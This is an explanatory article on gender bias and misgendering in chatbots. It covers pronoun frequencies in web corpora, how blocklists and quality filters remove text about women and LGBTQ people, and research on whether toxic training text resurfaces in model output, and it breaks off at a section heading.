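# Gender bias in chatbot training data and how it leads to misgendering

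## What do gender bias and misgendering mean when the speaker is a chatbot?

Gender bias in a chatbot is a systematic tendency to portray or serve people differently according to their gender. Misgendering is a narrower problem, which means referring to a person with pronouns or other gendered words that do not match their gender identity. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that replies to users in ordinary language. Its only information is usually the large collection of text its developers trained it on and whatever the user has typed. Both problems therefore depend on how English marks gender and on how developers turn text into a model.

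### Sex, gender identity and pronouns

Sex is a classification by bodily characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or something else. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex they were assigned at birth, while a cisgender person's matches it. Non-binary people have a gender identity that is not simply man or woman. They include genderfluid people, whose identity shifts over time, and agender people, who do not experience gender. Many non-binary people also consider themselves transgender.

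Sex-gender conflation means treating a person's gender as the same as their sex, or as determined by it. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) describes an everyday "folk" version of this idea, in which there are exactly two genders, a person's gender never changes, and gendered words match it perfectly. People disagree about whether identity or sex should decide which pronoun is correct, and a later section covers that dispute.

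English marks gender in only a few places, mainly the pronouns "he" and "she", nouns such as "mother", and titles such as "Mr". Singular "they" refers to one person. Speakers have used it since the fourteenth century for someone unknown or unspecified, as in "somebody forgot their coat", but its use for a named person who has asked for it is newer. A neopronoun is a coined pronoun that a person uses instead of "he", "she" or "they", such as xe/xem/xyr or ze/hir/hirs.

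None of these words reveals an identity. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) surveyed 19 non-binary people who knew something about AI. Sixteen used "they", but five used "she", three used "he", and six used more than one set. The sample was tiny and nearly all white, but larger surveys also found a mix of pronouns. The Gender Census (2025), a volunteer-run annual survey for people who do not fit wholly into "man" or "woman", drew 43,096 usable responses, mostly from people aged 30 or under who found it through social media or word of mouth. In what appears to be its 2022 round, 32.7% of respondents chose she/her among their pronouns and 40.4% chose he/him, according to the news site Trans Writes. The Trevor Project's *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect* (2025)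 covers 12,174 transgender and non-binary Americans aged 13 to 24. Only 15% of the whole sample used "they" and nothing else, though this figure does not separate non-binary respondents from the rest.

To get a pronoun right, a chatbot has to use the one that the person or the text has already given, which doesn't require working out anyone's identity. A pronoun doesn't establish someone's gender either, so if a user mentions that a colleague goes by "she", then "she" is correct, but "this woman" is a guess.

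### From web text to chatbot

Most developers publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented a family of models from the first web pages to the finished chatbot and released the data for each stage.

A model first learns from a collection of text called a training corpus. For Olmo 3, the team gathered web pages, academic PDFs, computer code and Wikipedia. They removed duplicates, then used automatic classifiers to sort the web pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 grades of quality. The quality classifier was trained with explanations and chatbot conversations as examples of good text. The team then took more pages from some groups than from others. In one of their examples, they discard the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times. Other developers also drop documents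 that contain any word on a blocklist. Olmo 3's classifiers sort pages by topic and quality rather than gender, but selecting pages this way still affects how often non-binary people and neopronouns appear in the training text.

Software then splits the text into tokens, the units a model processes and generates. A token may be a whole word or part of one, and rare words tend to be split into several tokens.

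Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Olmo 3 was pretrained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then went through two much shorter stages on more carefully chosen text. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing a document but not yet much use for answering a question.

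Post-training turns a base model into a chatbot. For Olmo 3, this meant imitating example answers to requests, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and practising on tasks where a program can check the result. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed one Olmo 3 model through this whole process. Post-training made the model more likely to treat a worker of unspecified gender as a woman. The base model's job stereotypes remained, although many people expect post-training to remove bias absorbed earlier.

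### How a model picks a pronoun

A language model chooses the pronoun in "___ is a librarian" the same way it chooses any other word. It assigns a probability to each candidate, then either picks the most probable one or draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities.

Dev and colleagues ran this kind of sentence through BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks, where a chatbot adds words at the end. They swapped in a long list of occupations and averaged the results:

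| Pronoun | Jobs stereotyped as male | Jobs stereotyped as female | 180 common jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.578 | 0.179 | 0.548 |
| she | 0.156 | 0.417 | 0.213 |
| they | 0.127 | 0.106 | 0.109 |
| xe | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

These sentences don't state anyone's gender. Changing the job is enough to change whether "he" or "she" is more likely, while the probability of "they" stays near one in nine whatever the job. On these averages, a system that always chose the most likely candidate would never write "they", and one that chose at random in proportion to the averages would write "xe" about once in 62,000 attempts. BERT is outdated and its figures are weak evidence about current chatbots, but current chatbots still choose among candidates in this way.

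Earlier text shifts the probabilities. If the previous sentence contained "xyr appointment", a model that has learned how pronouns work should make "xe" the most likely pronoun. Using the pronoun that the text has already given for a person is called pronoun fidelity. Dev and colleagues tested it with 919 names that are unisex or only weakly tied to one sex, in pairs of sentences where the first supplied a possessive pronoun and the second had a blank. BERT filled the blank correctly 86% of the time after "his", 79% after "her", 52% after "their", and never after "xir" or "zir".

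### Three different faults

People use "gender bias" for several failures that have different causes and need different fixes. The differences are clear when, for example, a user asks a chatbot to write a reference letter for a colleague called Sam.

If a user says that Sam uses "xe" and the chatbot writes a letter that calls Sam "he", the chatbot has misgendered Sam in the plainest sense. Anyone can check the error by comparing the letter with the request.

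If the user gave only a name and a job, and the letter still says "he", the chatbot has assumed a gender that nobody stated. Sam may well be a man, in which case the chatbot hasn't misgendered anyone and the user won't notice the assumption. People make the same kind of assumption. Cao and Daumé point out that many English speakers picture a woman when they hear that someone's cousin is a librarian. Gadhia and colleagues test the two situations separately, using one set of prompts that states a gender and another that leaves it out.

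A chatbot can get every pronoun right in Sam's letter and still stereotype a group or leave it out. It might praise a woman for warmth and a man with an identical record for leadership, or offer a form with only "Mr" and "Mrs" on it. Omitting a group from a text, or treating it as if it did not exist, is usually called erasure. Dev and colleagues cite Genderify, a service that offered to identify people's gender from a name or email address, with only two possible answers.

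Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. A chatbot that called everyone "they" would never assume that a nurse is a woman, but it would misgender any transgender woman who had told it that she uses "she".

### Two kinds of harm

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) divide the harms of bias into two kinds, a distinction that most later work has kept. Allocational harm arises when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, between social groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist.

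A letter that calls Sam "he" throughout does representational harm. Cao and Daumé give a hypothetical example of allocational harm, in which software that scans résumés misses part of a candidate's work history because he has transitioned and the older documents use a different pronoun. A service that works worse for some people doesn't fit neatly into either category. Blodgett and colleagues classify unequal performance as representational harm, but a user who cannot get a usable letter from a chatbot has also gone without something that other users received.

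There is less evidence of allocational harm than of representational harm. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that Blodgett and colleagues read, 30 gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some of the others measured a stereotype and assumed that it would lead to lost jobs. Dev and colleagues' respondents described harms that could occur, such as grading software marking "they" as an error or insurance claims being refused because a diagnosis and pronoun don't match. These are informed worries from people who would be harmed, but they don't show how often such harms occur.

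### How researchers came to study it

Early research on gender in language models used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that software computes for each word from the words that appear near it in a corpus. Arithmetic on these vectors can capture meaning. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the same arithmetic also produces the analogy in their title, and turns "doctor" into "midwife" and "carpentry" into "sewing". They proposed a way to remove such links.

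Their method needed "she" and "he" as opposite poles, which left no place for anyone else. It also required them to judge which associations between words and gender were legitimate. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) point out in *Gender Trouble in Language Models* that Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately kept the association of "she" with ovarian cancer and "he" with prostate cancer. A transgender man can have ovaries and go by "he", so the debiasing method itself conflated sex with gender.

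Dev and colleagues describe how treating gender as two categories harms people who fit neither. They counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021 and found over 15 million uses of "he", 4.8 million of "she" and about 4,500 of "xe", most of which named an organisation. "They" appeared 4.9 million times, largely as a plural. In word vectors built from Wikipedia, the nearest neighbours of "she" included "her" and "woman", while those of "xe" included "gtx" and "py", which shows that the vectors did not capture "xe" as a word for a person.

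From this, Dev and colleagues hypothesized a four-step cycle. Models trained on text that mostly omits non-binary people reproduce the omission. Readers take the output as a reliable picture of the world. Writers then leave non-binary people out of their own work or stereotype them, and other models absorb the same ideas. The new text widens the gap for the next models trained on it. Their counts and tests support the first step, but the researchers did not measure whether people write differently after reading a model's output, which the cycle depends on.

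Research on gender bias had a similar gap. *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) surveyed 176 papers on gender bias in natural language processing, the field that builds language software, in two rounds. In the first round, 118 of 126 papers (93.6%) treated gender as binary. In the second, which covered papers from 2020 and 2021, 41 of 50 (82%) did. Later authors, including Hafner and colleagues, quote "over 93%" for the whole survey, but the combined figure is 159 of 176, or about 90%. More than half of the papers never clearly defined gender. Several measured it with a word list that included "uterus" and "testosterone", and one called the sentence "he gave birth" meaningless, though transgender men do give birth. In the first round, Devinney and colleagues found only one paper, by Cao and Daumé, that included transgender people in both its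 theory and its method.

The drop from 93.6% to 82% suggests some progress, though the second round was a small sample, and in more than half of its inclusive papers researchers had trouble applying the idea in their experiments. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed ten years of work from four leading venues, a period that overlaps with Devinney's. Of 151 papers on gender bias, 138 considered only men and women, and 114 of those listed this as a limitation. The usual explanation was that the datasets researchers already had came with only two gender labels.

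## Which people and pronouns appear in training text, and what do filters remove?

Most large training corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers then discard much of it with filters meant to remove junk, pornography and abuse. Men outnumber women in the raw pages, and neopronouns barely appear. Filtering changes these proportions, but the direction depends on the filter.

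### Counting pronouns

Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023), in *MISGENDERED*, searched three corpora for eleven sets of pronouns. C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), which Google researchers used to train the T5 model, is a filtered copy of one month of Common Crawl. OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times. The Pile mixes web pages with other sources. The last two columns below are ratios calculated from the counts. Each pronoun's count includes its other forms, so "he" also covers "him" and "his".

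| Corpus | he | she | they | xe | "he" per "she" | "he" per "xe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 552.7 million | 348.0 million | 769.3 million | 2.5 million | 1.6 | 221 |
| OpenWebText | 15.8 million | 5.5 million | 13.5 million | 2,300 | 2.9 | about 6,900 |
| The Pile | 161.9 million | 68.0 million | 180.4 million | 133,400 | 2.4 | about 1,200 |

Hossain and colleagues describe these figures as numbers of documents, but that can't be quite right for C4, because the finished corpus has only 365 million documents. They may have searched an unfiltered version, which has 1.1 billion, or counted the same document once for "he" and again for "his". Either way, the ratios are more useful than the totals, though they are also rough.

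"He" is also more common than "she" in other counts. *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias in text-generating models, gives the share of documents that contain each pronoun. In Common Crawl, 47.9% of documents had a form of "he" and 26.6% had a form of "she", a ratio of 1.8. The ratio was 2.7 in English Wikipedia and 3.8 in pages from Hacker News, a technology news site. Even in company filings, which *BeanCounter* (2024) collected as a low-toxicity corpus, the ratio was 1.6.

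*Llama 2* (2023) reports that in the training data for Meta's model of that name, only 28% of the documents with any gendered pronoun contained a form of "she". Meta's researchers warned that the model might therefore write "he" more often. Yet "female" appeared in more of the documents than "male" did, so which sex looks under-represented depends partly on which word is counted.

It is also unclear how much these imbalances affect a model's behaviour. *ROBBIE* compared how unevenly corpora mention different groups with how biased two chatbots were about those groups, and found no strong relation. But the comparison was indirect, because the corpora did not match the text the chatbots had learned from.

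### Why the counts for "xe" and "they" mislead

Text searches can overcount neopronouns because they match letters, whether or not those letters form a pronoun. Among the neopronouns Hossain and colleagues counted in C4, "e" had the most matches (248.7 million), followed by "co" (172.0 million). "Co" had 69 times as many matches as "xe", but one of its top results was a sign company's list of towns in Colorado. One of the top results for "e" was a line about the letter E. In the same study, language models used "co" correctly less often than "xe", which makes sense if hardly any of the matches for "co" were pronouns.

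"Xe" has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it is often the name of an organisation, as Dev and colleagues found in Wikipedia. The 2.5 million matches in C4 are therefore an upper limit, and the number that refer to a person could be far lower.

Stray matches also make it hard to compare corpora. Relative to "he", "xe" appears to be 31 times rarer in OpenWebText than in C4. This may be because Reddit users seldom share pages that use the pronoun, or because C4 has more product codes and abbreviations that contain "xe". The only way to tell is to read a sample of the matches.

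"They" is the most frequent pronoun in C4 and the Pile, but most of its uses are plural. One top result from the Pile, for example, was a Bible passage about Peter and John. Such sentences teach a model that "they" refers to several people, which helps little when a user says that Sam uses "they". None of these studies separates singular from plural uses, so the number of sentences in which "they" refers to one named person is unknown, and may be small even in a corpus with hundreds of millions of matches.

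### What C4's blocklist removes

The effects of filtering are easiest to see in C4, because Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published versions of it with and without the filters. The original developers started with Common Crawl's pages from April 2019. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages of placeholder text, pages that software did not recognise as English, and every page that contained a word from a blocklist of obscene and offensive terms. The blocklist was originally used to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

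The filter removes any page that contains even one word on the blocklist, regardless of context. The list includes "sex", so an article that explains how sex differs from gender identity would almost certainly be removed. T5's developers built its vocabulary from the filtered text, where "sex" was so rare that the vocabulary has no token for it, so the word is split into "s" and "ex".

The list reduced C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%. It removed 21% of the tokens, because the removed pages were about three times as long as the ones that stayed. A longer page is more likely to include a listed word, whatever its topic.

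Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, holding 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law, politics, religion and infant care.

To find out whose pages the list removed, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Here the two things are a mention *m*, meaning that a page contains a particular identity term, and a removal *r*, meaning that the blocklist drops the page:

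PMI(m, r) = log [ P(m and r) / (P(m) × P(r)) ]

P(m) is the share of pages that contain the term, P(r) is the share that the list removes, and P(m and r) is the share that contain the term and are removed. The fraction equals the removal rate among pages with the term divided by the removal rate among all pages. The list removes 7.6% of all pages. If it also removed 7.6% of the pages containing a term, the fraction would be 1 and the PMI would be zero. If it removed 15.2% of them, the fraction would be 2 and the PMI about 0.69, using natural logarithms. A negative PMI would mean that the list removes pages with the term less often than average.

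Dodge and colleagues calculated this for 22 search patterns covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The sexual orientation words "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual" had the highest values. The high value for "heterosexual" suggests that the list filters out talk of sexuality in general, which most affects groups that people describe by their sexuality.

PMI doesn't show whether a removal was a mistake, so the researchers read samples of 50 removed pages. Of the pages mentioning "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, compared with 36% of those mentioning "gay". Several of the harmless pages discussed same-sex marriage or dating. With samples this small, each percentage could be off by 12 or 13 points. The rest of the pages were offensive or sexual, so most of these removals were what the list's users wanted.

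These results provide little evidence about gender identity. None of the 22 patterns was a pronoun. They included "non-binary" and "trans", but the pattern for "trans" would also match an article on trans fats. Dodge and colleagues drew their conclusions about sexual orientation and did not read a sample of removed pages about transgender or non-binary people. The filter plausibly removed harmless pages about transgender people too, since many such pages must contain the word "sex", but the study did not measure this.

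### Women lose out to word lists, men to quality filters

Developers have several other ways to choose pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models to find out which methods their developers used, then tested seven filters on the same text.

Two of the filters were word lists, the one used for C4 and a list of slurs called Hatebase. Three were toxicity classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to judge whether a text is abusive. The other two were quality filters like those OpenAI used for GPT-3. To build each one, Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a program on 50,000 pages they treated as good and 50,000 random web pages. The program then rejected pages that were too unlike the good ones. The good pages came from Wikipedia for one filter and from OpenWebText for the other.

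The test text was five samples from Common Crawl's August 2024 pages, each with about 103,000 English documents. Software found people's names and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia. The average sample contained 128,025 mentions of identifiable people, and 21.5% of those mentions were of women.

The table shows how many mentions one filter of each kind removed. The last column is calculated from Stranisci and Hardmeier's counts. The toxicity classifier is the one used for Dolma, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

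| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women | Women's share of remaining mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

C4's blocklist removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men, but it removed so little that women's share of mentions fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The quality filter deleted a third of all mentions of women, about 9,100 per sample, which leaves a model fewer to train on. Women's share still rose by 3.2 points because the filter deleted a larger fraction of the mentions of men.

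The other word list and the other two classifiers also removed Western women more often than Western men. For one of these classifiers, Google's Perspective, the gap was tiny (0.13% against 0.11%), and there was no gap between post-colonial women and men. The second quality filter, based on Wikipedia, again removed men more often.

Pornography explains part of the pattern for word lists and classifiers. Among Western women, the occupation these filters removed most often was "pornographic actor", which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. The men whose text was removed had much the same occupations as men in general. A developer may well want to drop pornographic pages, but doing so removes a larger share of the text about women than of the text about men.

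Stranisci and Hardmeier did not establish why quality filters affect men more, but they showed that these filters are poor at removing abuse. The filter based on OpenWebText removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that a word list or classifier had marked as harmful, so harmful sentences made up a larger share of the text after filtering.

The study probably understates the effect of C4's word list. When testing word lists, the researchers counted only sentences that contained a listed word, whereas C4's developers removed the whole page. The sample is also limited to people well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, a group in which men are over-represented. The researchers classified everyone as a man or a woman, so the study cannot show what happens to non-binary people or whether filters treat transgender women differently from other women.

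### Filters and transgender people

A follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), addressed that gap by also searching for words that describe transgender, non-binary and other identities. It ran four filters on sentences from the same month of Common Crawl.

C4's word list flagged 76.8% of transgender mentions and 48.5% of cisgender ones. It flagged 66.9% of non-binary mentions, 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. Dolma's toxicity classifier, by contrast, flagged 20.5% of transgender mentions and 23.0% of cisgender ones, and it flagged non-binary mentions less often than mentions of men. Hatebase also flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, because its slurs target other groups.

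Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the figures do not mean that C4's list would remove three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people. They show that when at least one of these filters flags a sentence about a transgender person, C4's list usually flags it. In principle, the list could remove the same fraction of all sentences about each group and still produce this gap, if the other filters removed more of the sentences about cisgender people. A developer who used Dolma's classifier instead would lose a different set of sentences.

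The researchers also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The filters would probably be wrong less often on ordinary web text, because the sample deliberately included extra cases where the automated systems disagreed with one another.

A URL blocklist rejects pages by their web address, without examining their text. This takes little computation, but one bad entry can affect an entire site. For *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022) used a list designed for school internet controls to label "adult" pages in OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus. In the French part, 1,063 of the 32,870 pages with that label (3.2%) came from the website of Têtu, an LGBTQ magazine.

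When the researchers manually checked the first 100 pages labeled as adult, 77 were pornographic. Two of the other 23 were harmless pages from LGBTQ sites. Most of the rest came from addresses that may have hosted pornography before changing owners. OSCAR keeps the labeled pages in the corpus, but anyone who trains a model only on pages without that label will exclude Têtu, a French LGBTQ magazine, without noticing.

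### Filters that react to how people write

Filters can also exclude people because of how they write. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page in C4 and found that the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English, compared with 6.2% of pages in the English typical of white Americans. Their dialect software was trained on tweets and census data, so the estimates are rough, but the gap is very large.

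Filters may also remove queer slang from training text. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of such slang, includes a test of Dolma's filters. The researchers scored example sentences for toxicity and quality, then measured how well a model trained on Dolma could predict them. Terms with low quality scores were harder for the model to predict, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that quality filters, rather than toxicity classifiers, keep queer slang out of the training text.

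That is a reasonable guess from a correlation, but slang is informal and varied, so a model might find it hard to predict even without filtering. The possibility still matters because developers now rely heavily on quality scores. Olmo 3, for example, selects pages by quality grade, which can discard a far larger share of pages than C4's blocklist did. If neopronouns appear mostly in personal blogs and forum posts, a filter like that could make them rarer in training data even if its criteria don't mention gender.

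### What developers disclose

All of these tests require published filters and text, but most leading chatbots come from companies that publish neither. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, the reports for Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, xAI's Grok-2 and Amazon's Nova did not mention filtering harmful text before training, though the companies may have done so without reporting it. Google's report on Gemini stated only that the company removed harmful content according to its own policies. *Dolma* (2024), the paper that introduced the corpus, says that "we know next to nothing" about Claude's training data in its review of what other developers had revealed.

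A few companies have published pronoun figures for their training text but not the text itself. Meta did this for Llama 2, and Google reported that 41% of the documents used for its PaLM model contained a form of "they", 30% a form of "he" and 14% a form of "she". Outsiders can't check these figures or search the same text for other pronouns, such as "xe".

Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey covers reports up to 2024, so it doesn't show what these companies disclose about their current models, though it describes a trend towards disclosing less. The audits of 2025 and 2026 apply older filters to older text, and there seems to be no pronoun count like Hossain and colleagues' for any corpus released in those two years. Olmo 3 would be an obvious candidate for one because its training data is public. Someone could measure the quality filter's effect by counting how often "xe" and singular "they"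 refer to a person before and after filtering.

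## How do hostile ideas about men and women enter training text, and do they resurface?

"Toxic masculinity" refers to harmful ideas about manhood, such as the belief that men should dominate women, hide weakness and look down on men who seem feminine. People who use the term usually say they are criticising certain expectations of men, while critics object that the term makes masculinity itself sound like the problem.

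Some web pages express contempt for women, for transgender people or for men who break gender norms. Others argue about toxic masculinity, and may quote that contempt to condemn it or complain that the accusation is unfair to men. A language model learns from both kinds of page, because pretraining adjusts it to predict the text that comes next. An essay against the claim that "women are manipulative" still contains that phrase, but it also gives the model an example of someone rejecting it.

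### From forums to training text

Much openly hostile writing comes from the manosphere, a loose set of online communities concerned with men's issues. *Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities* (2024) describes its main branches. Men's rights activists campaign against feminist positions, while pickup artists and followers of The Red Pill coach men in seducing women. Men Going Their Own Way avoid women altogether. Incels ("involuntary celibates") have a nihilistic outlook that encourages harm to themselves or others. These communities write a great deal. *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (2024) draws on more than 4 million utterances from 50 manosphere subreddits (topic forums on Reddit), written over nine months of 2018.

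How much hostile text about men and women reaches chatbots is unknown. *Do language models have an issue with gender?* (Hafner, 2025) lists men's-rights Reddit threads and the comments under videos by Andrew Tate, an influencer known for misogyny, as examples of training text. It gives no amounts.

Reddit also affects training text indirectly. OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its GPT-2 model, from pages that Reddit users linked to, and OpenWebText was built the same way in imitation. A mostly male group therefore influenced which pages both corpora include, though neither contains the users' own Reddit conversations.

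Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found in *RealToxicityPrompts* that at least 212,000 pages in OpenWebText, or 3%, came from links on subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted access to). GPT-2's training text included at least 40,000 pages shared on the quarantined r/The_Donald and 4,000 shared on the banned r/WhiteRights. Many of these pages may be harmless, since hateful forums can also share ordinary news stories, but on average they were considerably more toxic than pages from other subreddits.

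### Who wrote GPT-3's training text?

Kuntz and Silva (2023), in *Who Authors the Internet?*, estimated that women wrote 26.5% of the training text for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI had published the proportions of its sources but not the text, so the researchers needed a stand-in for the authors of each source:

| Source | Share of training text | Estimated share by women | Basis of the estimate |
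|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 60% | 19% | Average for US patent owners (13%), Wikipedia editors (9%) and journalists (37%) |
| WebText2 | 22% | 31% | Women among Reddit users |
| Two book collections | 16% | 50% | Women among authors of recent books |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 9% | Women among Wikipedia editors |

Multiplying each source's share of the text by women's estimated share of that source, then adding the results, gives the total:

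0.60 × 19% + 0.22 × 31% + 0.16 × 50% + 0.03 × 9% ≈ 26.5%

The estimate that women wrote 19% of Common Crawl is the weakest number and also the most important. Kuntz and Silva based it on patents, Wikipedia and news because these were prominent among the 25 largest websites in C4, but those sites supply only about 1% of C4's text. If women wrote 40% of Common Crawl, the total would be 39%. The patent figure counts owners, although lawyers often draft the applications. The Reddit figure describes the people who shared links, who usually didn't write the linked pages.

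Kuntz and Silva acknowledge these problems and argue that having to guess shows why disclosure is needed. Their conclusion that men wrote most of the text is plausible, but their figure is given to a decimal place, which is far more precise than the method allows.

An author's gender also doesn't show how hostile a text is. Kuntz and Silva credit women with half of the books, yet *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that books were the most toxic source in the Pile. The classifier used in the study counted profanity as toxic, and novels contain a lot of it.

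### How much of the text is hateful?

Gehman and colleagues scored both Reddit-based corpora with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. In OpenWebText, 2.1% of pages scored at least 0.5 out of 1, compared with 4.3% in OpenAI's original, even though OpenAI had excluded some offensive subreddits.

In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) sampled 5.8 million English pages from late 2020 in Common Crawl and looked for hate speech in three ways. The HateSonar classifier flagged 4.0% of the pages, and the DELIMIT classifier flagged 5.2%. A list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.4% when they counted only pages with at least three matches, but would have flagged 17.8% if they had counted pages with at least one.

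The three methods often flagged different pages. In the samples the researchers read, the word list mostly caught racial slurs, while HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

Neither study gives a separate figure for misogyny or for hostility to transgender people. Kuntz and Silva point out that outsiders can't know how much misogynist text ChatGPT learned from, because they can't inspect what passed OpenAI's filters. But even a small percentage would be a lot of text. One percent of the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 is 59 billion.

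### Why classifiers misjudge sexism

Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. A calm paragraph arguing that women are unsuited to leadership may not meet that definition. Gehman and colleagues warn that such classifiers depend heavily on swearwords and slurs, so they can miss subtler prejudice.

*Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (Wald and Pfahler, 2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo, a small open model, which wrote that asexual people may have a physical or mental flaw that prevents them from earning money. A toxicity classifier scored this sentence 0.25 out of 1, presumably because it is politely worded. Sentiment scores, which rate how positive or negative a text sounds, can be even less reliable. Another model's reply insulted women's intelligence but scored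 a positive 0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Classifiers also flag harmless text. Gehman and colleagues note that classifiers overrate the toxicity of sentences that merely mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". If a woman quotes abuse she received to complain about it, a filter could delete her reply along with the original because both contain the same words. None of these studies counted how often filters delete such replies.

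One page from GPT-2's training text shows how hard the two kinds of writing can be to separate. It had circulated on r/The_Donald and seems to mock people on the left for tolerating misogyny against conservative women, but it does so by repeating crude insults about Melania Trump. Perspective scored it 0.84, which is reasonable for the wording but doesn't show which side the writer was on.

### Does hostile text change what a model writes?

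Several experiments show that toxic training text resurfaces in what a model writes. In one, Gehman and colleagues continued training two copies of GPT-2 on about 150,000 OpenWebText pages, giving one copy the toxic pages and the other the non-toxic ones. They then had the original model and both copies write many sets of 25 short passages without a prompt. The original produced at least one toxic passage in 33% of its sets, compared with 93% for the copy trained on toxic pages and 9% for the copy trained on non-toxic ones.

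The cleaner training didn't remove what GPT-2 had already learned. When the researchers gave that copy the beginnings of toxic sentences, 59% of its sets of continuations still included at least one that was toxic, compared with 88% for the original model.

Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on versions of C4 with different amounts of toxic text removed. Their strictest filter deleted 39% of the text and reduced the share of toxic continuations after prompts about gender, race and religion from 3.9% to 1.2%. The quality filters they tested made the models' output more toxic, which fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that such filters keep most harmful sentences.

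Both teams used Perspective to judge both the training text and the output. Their results therefore concern the rude, explicit hostility that Perspective can detect, and a model could pass these tests but still produce polite arguments that women are inferior.

Wald and Pfahler trained six copies of GPT-Neo, each on a different set of online discussions, to see how particular communities affect a model. Two sets covered finance, two covered COVID-19, and the others came from a Christian and a Muslim forum. Each model answered 266 prompts 50 times. The one trained on WallStreetBets, a stock-trading forum known for crude jokes, wrote the most abusive text. Its average sentiment was about the same for women (0.018) and men (0.017) but lower for transgender people (−0.052). In all seven models, including the original, prompts about transgender people drew more identity-based attacks than prompts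 about women or men, and the replies mentioned mental illness much more often.

The original GPT-Neo already had this tendency, so the forums can't be its only source. None of the six communities belonged to the manosphere. Kuntz and Silva mention a closer case, a prank model trained on 134 million posts from the Politically Incorrect board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism and misogyny. Its creator thought it reproduced the board's offensiveness and nihilism very well, but that is only an impression.

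Sexist associations can also come from text that isn't hostile. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched Dolma for sentences that mentioned any of 220 occupations alongside words about men or women. Words about women were more common for only 28 of the occupations. Ordinary biographies and news stories could produce this imbalance. An OLMo model trained on Dolma repeated it and slightly exaggerated it. Later training left the job stereotypes in place, as Gadhia and colleagues also found with Olmo 3.

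Chatbots now rarely express open contempt for women. Hafner writes that early models answered "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes, while modern ones refuse to answer. She argues that post-training hides these associations without removing them. Gehman's experiment supports this for GPT-2, but it doesn't show how much remains in a current chatbot.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

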